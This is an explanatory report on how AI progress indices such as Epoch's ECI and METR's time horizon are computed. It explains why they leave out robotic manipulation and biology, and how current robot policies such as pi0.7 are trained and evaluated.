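# Progress in robotics and biology that AI benchmarks do not yet track

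## What it means for a capability to go untracked

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly by giving each new system the same tests as the last one and comparing the scores. The best-known tests are programming tasks, mathematics problems and written questions, which are cheap to set and which a computer can usually mark. Two large fields, robotics (particularly the handling of objects) and biology, fit this arrangement badly. In biology, some AI systems answer researchers' questions and help plan experiments, and others predict how molecules and cells behave. By late 2026 both fields have plenty of tests, but the results are seldom included in the overall figures people quote for how fast AI is improving, so anyone who follows only those figures learns little about either field.

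### Benchmarks and how they wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the standard test of AI programming, has 500 problems based on faults that people reported and repaired in open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the unrepaired code, and must write its own repair. It solves the problem only if the repair passes every hidden test, which together check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken. Its score is the share of problems it solves. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in about six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

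A benchmark score is easier to interpret alongside a human baseline, which is the score that people get on the same tasks. If trained biologists answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, the baseline is 60%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions and tools as the AI system. That seems right for everyday reasoning but not very useful for a question about gene regulation, where most such adults would be guessing. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, developers should state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Readers need these details to interpret a claim that a model is "better than experts".

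A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, uses GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as its usual example in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). A model can beat the human baseline long before saturation, and the benchmark is still useful as long as better models score clearly higher than the others.

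*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of saturation and applies it to 60 text benchmarks. The index uses the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly how far apart two equally good models would score by chance on a test of that size. If R is this ratio, the index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the benchmark can barely separate the top five models and close to 0 when the best and fifth-best are well apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation.

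That count depends heavily on how the index is defined. The index treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate. Suppose the top five models score between 78% and 81% on a 500-question test. The index is about 0.94 with this discount, which is very high saturation, and about 0.25 with all 500 questions counted, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues removed the discount on their own data, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation band. The index also doesn't account for the maximum score, so a benchmark on which the top five models all score about 30% would count as saturated too. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and it may end when a new kind of model arrives.

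Contamination means that a model obtained the answers, or material that reveals them, without using the ability being tested. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a short snippet of one SWE-bench Verified task, the model reproduced the original human fix, including the exact condition in the code. Every frontier model OpenAI probed could reproduce the fix or details of the problem text for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but its later audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

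Keeping a test secret only partly protects it from contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a private clinical-genomics test built from published case reports. Nobody leaked the questions, but the reports were on the web, so a model may have read the evidence behind each answer in training. This matters more in biology than it does for newly written mathematics puzzles, because a biologist setting a question usually needs a published finding to mark the answer against.

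### Three ways to go untracked

Sometimes a capability goes untracked because no test for it exists, and people can only guess whether AI has it. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) asks whether AI can walk a less-skilled technician through repairing a broken machine on a factory floor. It guesses that this is still out of reach and suggests that benchmarks might help clarify the matter.

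A capability can also go untracked when tests exist but nobody repeats them on comparable terms over time. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay by a researcher who once ran a robotics competition, describes robotics as having "many benchmarks, but few evolving leaderboards". Its example is PolaRiS, a simulated test whose results agree well with those on physical robots. Its developers picked the entrants when they wrote their paper, and the list has been closed since. Another problem, raised in *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, is that there are so many simulated benchmarks that a laboratory can choose the subset on which its own system does best. Even if one laboratory's result from 2025 and another's from 2026 are both honest, they don't show a trend if they come from different tests.

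The equivalent problem in biology is reporting. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three developers gave some of the recommended details, but they reported many inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports. Three reports from one season are a small sample, and practice may have improved since. Still, a reader comparing one company's biology score with another's, or with the same company's score a year later, often could not have known whether the conditions matched.

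The remaining possibility is that a usable series exists but the aggregate indices leave it out. An aggregate index combines an AI model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The main one in this report is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* page listed 59 tests in September 2026. None is a robotics test or is devoted to biology, although general science sets such as GPQA Diamond contain some biology questions. Epoch AI also tracks some benchmarks that it doesn't count in the index. Only seven of the 13 benchmarks it began tracking in July 2026 feed the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

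A test can be left out of the ECI because of how it is scored. RoboArena, one of the few robot leaderboards that keep taking new entrants, has volunteers compare systems in pairs on a real robot arm. Such comparisons normally produce an Elo rating, as in chess. The ECI needs scores between 0 and 1, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives this as the reason for excluding Elo-style benchmarks. Pairwise comparison suits expensive robot trials because it uses few trials, each a direct comparison, but the ECI can't use the results as they stand.

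In 2026 the main problems in tracking robotics and biology are that tests are not repeated in comparable form and are left out of the indices. A shortage of tests is a smaller problem, so an untracked capability may still have been tested. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI, covers two established benchmarks, RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K, in its robotics section. The OECD publishes indicators of AI capability in nine domains, which include manipulation and robotic intelligence but not biology or any other science. These indicators are a trial version and describe levels of ability in words, so they do not yet form a series that shows change over time.

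Besides RoboArena, at least two robot leaderboards, RoboLab-120 and MolmoSpaces, had recent updates when the leaderboard essay appeared. Repeated, comparable measurement has therefore begun, though the three don't all rank the same system first. Other very important abilities have hardly been measured, especially the ability to handle unfamiliar objects and rooms.

### The two domains

Manipulation is a robot grasping, moving, assembling or otherwise handling objects. Navigation is getting from one place to another. People often lump the two together as "robotics", which hides how far ahead navigation is. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, found robots already delivering food to paying customers and inspecting underwater cables and pipes, while most manipulation tasks remained in the laboratory. They attribute the gap mostly to tolerance for error. A robot can be 10 centimetres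 off when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass. A navigating robot also has no contact forces to manage, and what works for it in simulation is more likely to work in the real world. The main exception is warehouse picking, where the owner can design the building around the robot and the roboticists they interviewed put reliability above 99%.

A policy is the program that turns a robot's camera images, joint readings and instructions into movements. Developers train it on examples instead of programming each motion. Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, has shown a robot unlocking a door and a lockbox with a key. The robot lines up the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to Rivière and Denain that the company had trained it on those particular locks. The same company's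 π0.6 policy folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. Of these two demonstrations, only the folding is evidence of transfer. A policy trained on the lock used in the test is in much the same position as a language model trained on the test's answers. This can happen without any deception, because training on the target task is the normal way to get a good robotics demonstration.

Teleoperation is a person controlling the robot remotely. Developers use it to collect training data, and it can also provide a baseline for what a person achieves with the same arms and cameras. Demonstration videos of teleoperated robots can mislead, because they show what the hardware can do but not what the policy can do. Rivière and Denain judged that the plant-watering shown by 1X's household robot Neo did not appear to be autonomous. They left teleoperated robots out of their assessment, along with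 robots that follow a fixed script, which excluded the large majority of industrial robots now in use.

AI models used in biology also fall into two groups. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, read and write about biology to answer questions, interpret results and propose experiments. Specialised biological models learn mainly from data such as protein structures, DNA or cell measurements. The best known is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Evaluators mark a language model's answers against a key or a rubric. They test a specialised model such as AlphaFold, which cannot answer written questions, by comparing its predictions with laboratory measurements.

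This makes specialised models hard for any general index to measure. The ECI drops a model with fewer than four benchmark scores, and Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own domain. A large advance in protein prediction, or a stall, could leave the index unchanged.

### Describing a task and completing it

A language model asked how to fold a shirt will probably give a good answer, such as laying it face down, folding each side towards the middle with its sleeve, and bringing the hem up to the collar. An examiner could give that answer full marks. A robot policy that folds the shirt has to find an edge in a crumpled heap, grip a single layer of cloth, and detect when the cloth slips. Every small error changes the next camera image, so errors build up, and a policy's quality depends partly on how well it recovers from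 them. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* gives this as the reason a fixed list of correct answers can't test a robot at all, so someone has to let the robot act and check how the shirt ends up.

Results for robots handling clothes are quite unlike exam marks, because they depend on the garment and include speed as well as success. Rivière and Denain record that Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, and that its robot takes about twenty times as long as a person with a T-shirt that is inside out.

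Epoch AI staff laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA product, gave AI models the instruction manual, and asked at which step each part is first used. The best models scored about 40%. Epoch AI had no strong human baseline, but its light experiments suggested that people can do the task in well under half an hour. The test covers only reading the manual, so a model could score 100% without assembling anything. For physical assembly, the closest demonstration that Rivière and Denain found was a robot at Berkeley that positions one type of wooden plank while a person does all the screwing.

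Robots can also get better at physical tasks in ways that no written test would measure. A policy from the company DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in a continuous 24-hour run, with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. A robot doesn't need to be able to explain folding to do it. Written scores set neither a lower nor an upper limit on what a robot can do with its hands, though better language models probably help somewhat because they can supply the planning. The robotics company Figure, for example, has connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help them keep track of what they have done.

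In biology, the written half is the protocol, the step-by-step procedure for an experiment. The other half is wet-lab work, which means handling physical biological material. The polymerase chain reaction, the routine method for copying a chosen stretch of DNA, involves both. A language model can explain why the mixture is heated to separate the strands, cooled so that short primers attach, and warmed again so that an enzyme builds the copies. It can also list the ingredients and explain what each is for. But getting copies of the right stretch also depends on measuring a few millionths of a litre accurately, using an enzyme that has not spoiled, and keeping stray DNA out of the tube. A failed reaction usually shows up as a missing or smeared band on a gel, which is not enough to tell which of these went wrong. A grader can mark a correct explanation in seconds, but finding out whether it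 led to a result takes someone most of an afternoon, and then several more attempts to rule out luck.

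## How overall AI trends are computed and which domains they include

Claims about how fast AI is improving overall often rest on either the ECI, which Epoch AI computes from scores on many benchmarks, or the time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, computes from its own set of tasks. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Both figures come from fitting an S-shaped curve to test results. Neither covers robots handling objects or work in a wet lab, and the way the curves work makes these harder to add than it might seem.

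### From many scores to one number

Few AI models have been tested on all the same benchmarks. A model from 2023 has scores on benchmarks that are now too easy to be worth running, and often has none on the benchmarks of 2026. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, applied the idea to AI models, using around 40 benchmarks from Epoch AI's collection.

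Before fitting anything, Epoch AI converts every score to a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing on a four-choice test gets about 25%, so Epoch AI sets that score to 0, and a raw score of 70% becomes 0.6. It also allows for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of its Tier 1–3 questions, so a score of 57% on them counts as 1. If a model has several results on one test, for example with different amounts of thinking time, Epoch AI uses only the highest.

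The fit then gives each AI model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

Suppose a benchmark has difficulty D = 150 and slope a = 0.1, and a model has ability C = 160. Then a(C − D) is 1, and the expected score is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI knows only the scores, so it has to estimate the models' abilities from them. Suppose model X scores 73% on that benchmark and model Y scores 50%, which puts X 10 points ahead in ability. On a harder benchmark with the same slope, X scores 27% and a newer model, Z, scores 50%, which puts Z 10 points ahead of X. Z is therefore 20 points ahead of Y, although Y and Z have no test in common. The real calculation uses all the scores at once and estimates the benchmarks' slopes and difficulties along with the models'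 abilities.

Slopes vary a good deal. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of about 145, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark separates similar models well, but only for a short time, because the leading models soon pass through its useful range.

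The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a gain of 14 points raises a score from 50% to 80%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter.

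### The change of method in November 2026

Epoch AI used to choose the values that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. On 4 November 2026, it announced a switch to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope. Epoch AI publishes the average of each AI model's range as its ECI, along with a 90% interval. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI made the change to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to allow direct comparison between models.

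The new version lets the amount of noise differ between benchmarks, and its formula shows why saturated benchmarks are so uninformative. If scores on a benchmark typically scatter by 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%, Epoch AI's formula gives a scatter of 6 points around 90% and 2 points around 99%. But the curve relating ECI to scores is nearly flat at the top, so even a small scatter there corresponds to a large difference in ECI. With a slope of 0.1, the scatter corresponds to about 4 ECI points at a score of 50%, 7 at 90% and 20 at 99%, and 20 points is well over a year of progress at the recent rate.

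Epoch AI has also tightened its rule for including a model. Four benchmark scores used to be enough, but now at least four must fall between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling. A system that scores very high on one kind of task and very low on all others will usually be excluded, however many benchmarks it is tested on.

The beta distribution, which describes the scatter in the new version, can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI replaces a score of 1 with 0.999. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the results. That is plausible because the fit uses the logarithm of a score's distance from 1, which is about −6.9 for 0.999 and −9.2 for 0.9999. The effect should be largest for the leading models, which have most of the perfect scores.

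Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, comparing the ECI with IQ and arguing that modelling assumptions determine the size of these steps. That seems right about the spacing, because a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, though it would mostly leave the models in the same order. Claims that progress has doubled in speed are therefore less secure than claims that one model is better than another.

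### What the ECI includes

Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks in the September 2026 list itself and takes scores for another 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, mostly older tests, it uses scores that developers reported. Most of the benchmarks cover programming, mathematics, puzzles, general knowledge and office-style computer work. PIQA and VPCT probably come closest to testing physical skill, though neither requires a model to move anything. PIQA consists of written questions about everyday objects, and in VPCT a model looks at a picture of ramps and predicts where a ball will land.

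The ECI includes a little written biology through general tests, but nobody could separate it from the rest of the index afterwards. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, of which its own subject labels class 19 as biology, 86 as physics and 93 as chemistry. A model that got all 19 biology questions wrong could still score 90%. If a new model improved only by answering ten more biology questions correctly, its raw score would rise by five percentage points on one of the 59 benchmarks. MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, two broad sets of exam-style questions, also contain biology, but their total scores combine it with other subjects.

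Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the index for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, but none for biology or robotics. For the software and mathematics versions, Epoch AI keeps each test's difficulty and slope from the general index and recalculates each model's ability using only the tests in that domain. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does better on mathematics than its other results would suggest.

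These versions can't show which domain is improving fastest, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Even if mathematics scores had been rising twice as fast as the rest, the long-run mathematics line would look the same. A biology version built the same way would help compare models with each other, but it wouldn't independently measure how fast AI is progressing in biology.

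The cybersecurity version of the index is an encouraging precedent for covering biology. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 and fitted them together with the existing tests. It could do the same for written biology tests, since the models evaluated on them are largely the ones evaluated on mathematics and programming. The main task would be collecting comparable scores.

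The method can compare robot policies with other systems only if some systems have taken both robot tests and written tests, just as model X linked the two benchmarks in the example above. If one group of systems takes only robot tests and another takes only written tests, the data cannot determine the position of one group relative to the other. Raising every robot policy and every robot benchmark by 50 points would not change the predicted scores, because the formula depends only on the difference C − D. Specialised biological models such as AlphaFold have the same problem. A system that both answered written questions and controlled a robot arm could link the two groups, but a single such system would be a weak link, because the groups' relative position would depend entirely on how typical that system was.

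### METR's time horizon

METR uses almost the same curve, but it measures difficulty by timing people. If h is a model's 50% time horizon and t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

The logarithm of h replaces ability, the logarithm of t replaces difficulty, and β is the slope. METR found an average β of roughly 0.6 on its original tasks. With that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon should complete half of the two-hour tasks, about 65% of the one-hour tasks and about 35% of the four-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability would be about 24 minutes.

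The human times come mainly from contractors who average about five years of relevant experience. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these contractors usually get the same instructions and tools as the model, and that METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. METR then runs each model six times on every task. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long a model works on them, and a model is often several times faster than the person. It also averages uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

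METR's suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. METR says this makes them cleaner than most paid work. It also says that models do worse on messier tasks, and when METR judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

The time horizon no longer provides a usable measurement of the strongest systems, even in software. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The page showed no later measurement in September 2026. METR also says that it can't evaluate every notable model, and it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without a published horizon.

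METR's time horizons are also one of the 59 inputs to the ECI. When the ECI was launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. This agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but because the two measures overlap, it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both measures might come from a shared flaw, since developers and testers choose benchmarks with current models in mind.

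### METR's study of other domains

In July 2025 METR examined whether its software results were typical. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* uses nine existing benchmarks with public scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. METR did not run new tests on all of them, which made the study easier to do but made it rely on other people's data.

METR estimated both the horizon and the slope where scores were available for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups. Many benchmarks published only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both values. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and solved for the horizon that would produce the observed average. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%. The shortcut is less reliable when a model's horizon is far from the typical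 length of the tasks.

The results, which describe models up to early or mid-2025, varied much more in level than in direction:

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes or more | about 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | a different measure, based on time between failures | about 20 months |

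Quantities with different doubling times diverge quickly. Over two years, one that doubles every three months, as METR's time horizon on a mock mathematics contest did, grows 256-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but both of these rates are exponential.

The result for computer use is suggestive for robotics. Computer use was about two years behind the written domains but improving at a similar rate. OSWorld, one of the benchmarks METR used, has a model operate an ordinary desktop computer from screenshots. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. The model often had a reasonable idea of what to do but missed the target, a mild version of the difficulty a robot has handling a glass or a key. Still, models did about as badly on WebArena, where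 they could read a web page's underlying structure, so poor aim was probably not the only problem.

METR's study included few domains with short time horizons, so METR could not tell whether such domains usually catch up or stall. The study therefore gives little basis for expecting robot hands to catch up. Self-driving, the only physical task included, improved much more slowly than the other domains. But it is a navigation task, and the data come from one company's system, so it is weak evidence about whether manipulation will improve quickly or slowly.

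None of the nine benchmarks covered robotic manipulation or wet-lab work. RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, appears only in an appendix of possible future experiments, where METR suggests collecting results on individual tasks to see whether longer ones are harder. The same appendix lists ProtocolQA, a set of written questions about laboratory protocols from LAB-Bench, as a benchmark that still needs data on how long the questions take humans. Doing both would have added a simulation and a written test, but no measure of physical robot or lab work.

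The time a task takes humans may also not be the right measure for physical work. METR treats a time horizon as meaningful only if success rates fall clearly as tasks get longer. As a rule of thumb, it expects the odds of failure to rise by a factor of at least 1.28 each time task length doubles, and it excludes a benchmark when more than half of the models fall short of this.

Questions about videos failed this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length. METR suspects that answering a question about a longer video doesn't take many more steps.

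Manipulation could easily have the same problem. Picking one thin sheet of fabric off a pile takes a person only a few seconds, but it can be harder for a robot than pushing a box across a table for a minute. A long run also doesn't count as a long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so by its definition DYNA Robotics' 24-hour napkin run is a very short task done more than 850 times. The run is good evidence of reliability, which a 50% horizon isn't meant to measure.

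Much of the time in a wet lab is spent waiting. Growing bacteria overnight adds perhaps 12 hours to an experiment but very little difficulty, while a few minutes of careful pipetting can decide the result. A laboratory time horizon would therefore have to count only the hours in which someone is working or making decisions, and researchers would still need to check that these hours predict failure.

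METR also raises a selection problem that affects every domain it studied except self-driving. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. METR says it is plausible that people build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. If so, surveys of existing benchmarks will tend to show fast growth, and the domains without a usable data series are likely to include some where progress is slow.

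### Why a shared weakness can disappear from the statistics

Some researchers try to avoid choosing domains in advance. They give many models many tests and use factor analysis, a method from psychology, to find a small number of underlying abilities that would explain the scores. For example, if models that do well on algebra also do well on geometry and logic puzzles, the analysis may attribute performance on all three to one factor, which a researcher might call reasoning.

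The ADeLe Team, the research group behind a rival method called ADeLe, points out that this approach misses some abilities. Factor analysis works on differences between models, so it can't find an ability that nearly all of them have or nearly all lack.

Suppose 15 language models take ten written tests and one test of folding a shirt with a robot arm. Their written scores vary and tend to rise together, so the analysis extracts one or two factors from them. All 15 score zero on the shirt test. In factor analysis with standardised, uncorrelated factors, a test's variance is the sum of its squared loadings, which measure how strongly it depends on each factor, plus some variance unique to that test. The shirt scores have zero variance, so every loading must be zero too. Most software would reject the test because its correlation with the others is undefined. A spelling test on which all 15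 models scored 100% would drop out in the same way, so the analysis treats a skill that every model has mastered the same as one that none has.

If three of the models can fold shirts a year later, the scores will vary and a new factor may appear. A researcher who looked only at the factors might mistakenly conclude that the structure of AI ability had changed, because the first analysis could not show that the models lacked this ability.

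This seldom matters much with people, because human abilities vary in a fairly stable way from one generation to the next, but AI models change within months. The ADeLe Team cites three analyses of language models that found three factors, one factor and two factors, and attributes the disagreement to changing sets of models and narrow sets of tests. The analysis that found two factors, by Epoch AI, used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. An analysis can also miss a domain for the more ordinary reason that none of its tests requires the relevant ability.

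The ECI uses a different method from factor analysis but has a related weakness. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, the fit can show that the benchmark is much too hard for the models, but not by how much, or whether this year's models are closer than last year's. Adding a very hard robot test today would therefore have little effect on the index until some systems began to pass parts of it. The ADeLe Team also criticizes the ECI because its scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the fit, and because it reduces everything to one dimension. Epoch AI accepts the first criticism at least in part, since it says that values may shift slightly as new results come in.

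ADeLe starts from a list of 18 abilities, such as comprehension, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. Rubrics rate how much of each ability a question demands, and a model's results at each level of demand form its profile. In principle this avoids the blind spot, because a rubric can show that a task demands an ability even if every model fails the task.

The team tested ADeLe on 15 language models by predicting which questions each would get right on kinds of task the predictor had not seen. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored between 0.73 and 0.85, depending on the model. That accuracy is useful, but all the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and the team is arguing for its own method. The current list of abilities also omits motor skill, just as a set of benchmarks can. The team says ADeLe could be extended to robots, but someone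 would have to write those rubrics and find systems to test.

### Robotics in the AI Index

Both robotics benchmarks in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* are simulated. RLBench tests a robot arm, while BEHAVIOR-1K has a robot carry out household activities that require both handling objects and moving around. A success rate on either roughly indicates how well the best systems performed when Stanford HAI compiled the report.

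To measure a trend, researchers also need to run successive systems on the same test under the same conditions, including the same limit on training examples. Comparing robotics with other domains would also require a common scale. A gain of ten percentage points on RLBench represents a different amount of progress from the same gain on BEHAVIOR-1K, because the tests differ in difficulty and probably in how steeply scores rise with capability. Neither gain can be converted into ECI points.

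## What robots can now do in manipulation

The headline indices contain no robot tests, so evidence of how well robots handle objects comes from developers' demonstrations, a few commercial deployments and a small number of careful studies. In 2026, robots pick goods in warehouses reliably enough to be worth buying, and they fold clothes fairly well. They can't yet assemble furniture or cook an ordinary meal. Most of the reported success rates come from the companies that build the robots or train their policies.

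### How a policy folds a shirt

A vision-language-action model is a policy built on a model that already handles images and text. A well-documented example is π0.7, which Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues started with Gemma3, an open Google model with four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They added a smaller network of 860 million parameters, called the action expert, to produce the robot's movements.

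When two robot arms fold a crumpled T-shirt, the policy controlling them receives images from a front camera and a camera on each wrist, along with up to six earlier frames from each camera, spaced a second apart. It also receives the positions of the arms' joints and a written instruction such as "fold the shirt". It outputs a list of 50 small movements. Most of the company's robots make 50 of these a second, so the list covers one second of folding.

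The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 movements of each list, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and then switches to a new list based on newer pictures. If the shirt takes two minutes, the robot repeats this loop between 240 and 400 times. It discards half of every list because the cloth shifts as soon as a gripper touches it, so the later movements are based on a picture that is already out of date. The policy calculates each new list while the robot is working through the old one. In training, the developers simulated delays of up to 0.24 seconds so that the policy would work despite this overlap.

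The action expert starts from random numbers and adjusts them in five passes until they form a plausible set of movements. This method, called flow matching, helps when there is more than one good way to move, as is constantly the case with cloth. A person can lift a shirt by either shoulder, and the training examples will include both. A network that predicted the average of those examples might send the gripper to the middle of the collar, which wouldn't work for either fold. By starting from random numbers, the policy can end up at one shoulder or the other.

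For longer jobs, a second model breaks the task into written steps such as "open the fridge door". A third model, a world model, predicts how a scene will change and can generate a picture of what the cameras should see when the current step is finished. It replaces that picture at least every four seconds.

Some developers build the system around a world model. According to Rivière and Denain, the company 1X starts with a model that generates video and derives the robot's movements from the predicted video. This approach is attractive because it can use the plentiful video of people handling things, very little of which comes with joint positions. π0.7 gets some of the same benefit from its generated pictures. Ai and colleagues found that training went much faster with a picture of the goal, because the policy only had to work out which movements lead from the current image to the goal image.

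### Pretraining, fine-tuning and practice

A robot foundation model is a policy that developers pretrain on broad data and then usually adapt to particular tasks or robots. Most of the robot data comes from teleoperation. A person folds a shirt through the robot's arms while a computer records the images, joint positions and movements. Training then adjusts the policy to raise the average of

log π(a | o, C),

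where a is the demonstrator's next 50 movements, o is the recent images and joint positions, and C is the prompt. In other words, training makes the demonstrator's actual movements as probable as possible in the situation the demonstrator faced. For π0.7, Physical Intelligence combined recordings from many kinds of robot in laboratories and homes with videos filmed from people's own viewpoint, as well as ordinary web data such as questions about images.

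Fine-tuning is further training on one task. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist who devised the Robot Olympics, a set of hard household challenges for robots, says developers usually have someone teleoperate the robot through the task hundreds of times, then train a model on the recordings. Physical Intelligence attempted the challenges and reported that most needed less than nine hours of task data.

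Learning by imitation provides few examples of how to recover from mistakes, because skilled demonstrators rarely drop a sleeve or grab two layers of cloth. A policy can get such examples from its own attempts. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, which it trained by reinforcement learning, a method that makes actions more likely when they lead to good results. The company used this method to produce specialist policies for laundry, espresso and box building.

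π0.7 learned from recordings of those specialists, and also from failed and clumsy attempts. To stop it from copying the failures, people labelled each recording with its quality on a scale of 1 to 5 and marked the stretches that contained mistakes. The prompt also gives the length of the recording, as a measure of speed. When the robot is working for real, the prompt always asks for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast run.

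The labels seem to matter a great deal. Ai and colleagues sorted their T-shirt and shorts demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. The policy kept improving with more data when the data was labeled, even though average quality was falling, but more data could make it worse when the labels were left out. A version trained without the robot's own attempts completed less work per hour on all four tasks they compared.

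### A controlled comparison of pretrained policies

Companies rarely train a second policy from scratch for comparison, so their demonstrations can't show whether pretraining caused the results. The TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute made this comparison in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. The team pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned them on individual tasks, and compared them with policies trained only on the same task. It ran 1,800 trials on real robots and, according to Rivière and Denain, 47,000 in simulation.

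The people running the robots did not know which policy they were testing. They ran the policies in random order and used an image overlay to return objects to matching starting positions. Each policy got 50 real-world trials per task and condition. The team also scored partial progress, which helps on long tasks where complete success is rare.

On three fairly simple real-world tasks that the pretraining data had included, the fine-tuned policy was clearly better than the single-task policy on two and indistinguishable from it on the third. The team then tried five long tasks that pretraining had not covered, such as installing a bicycle brake rotor and slicing an apple. The fine-tuned policy had a clearly higher success rate on two of these and made clearly more progress on four. The single-task policy never succeeded at setting a breakfast table, and a pretrained policy did better with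 only 15% of the demonstrations for that task.

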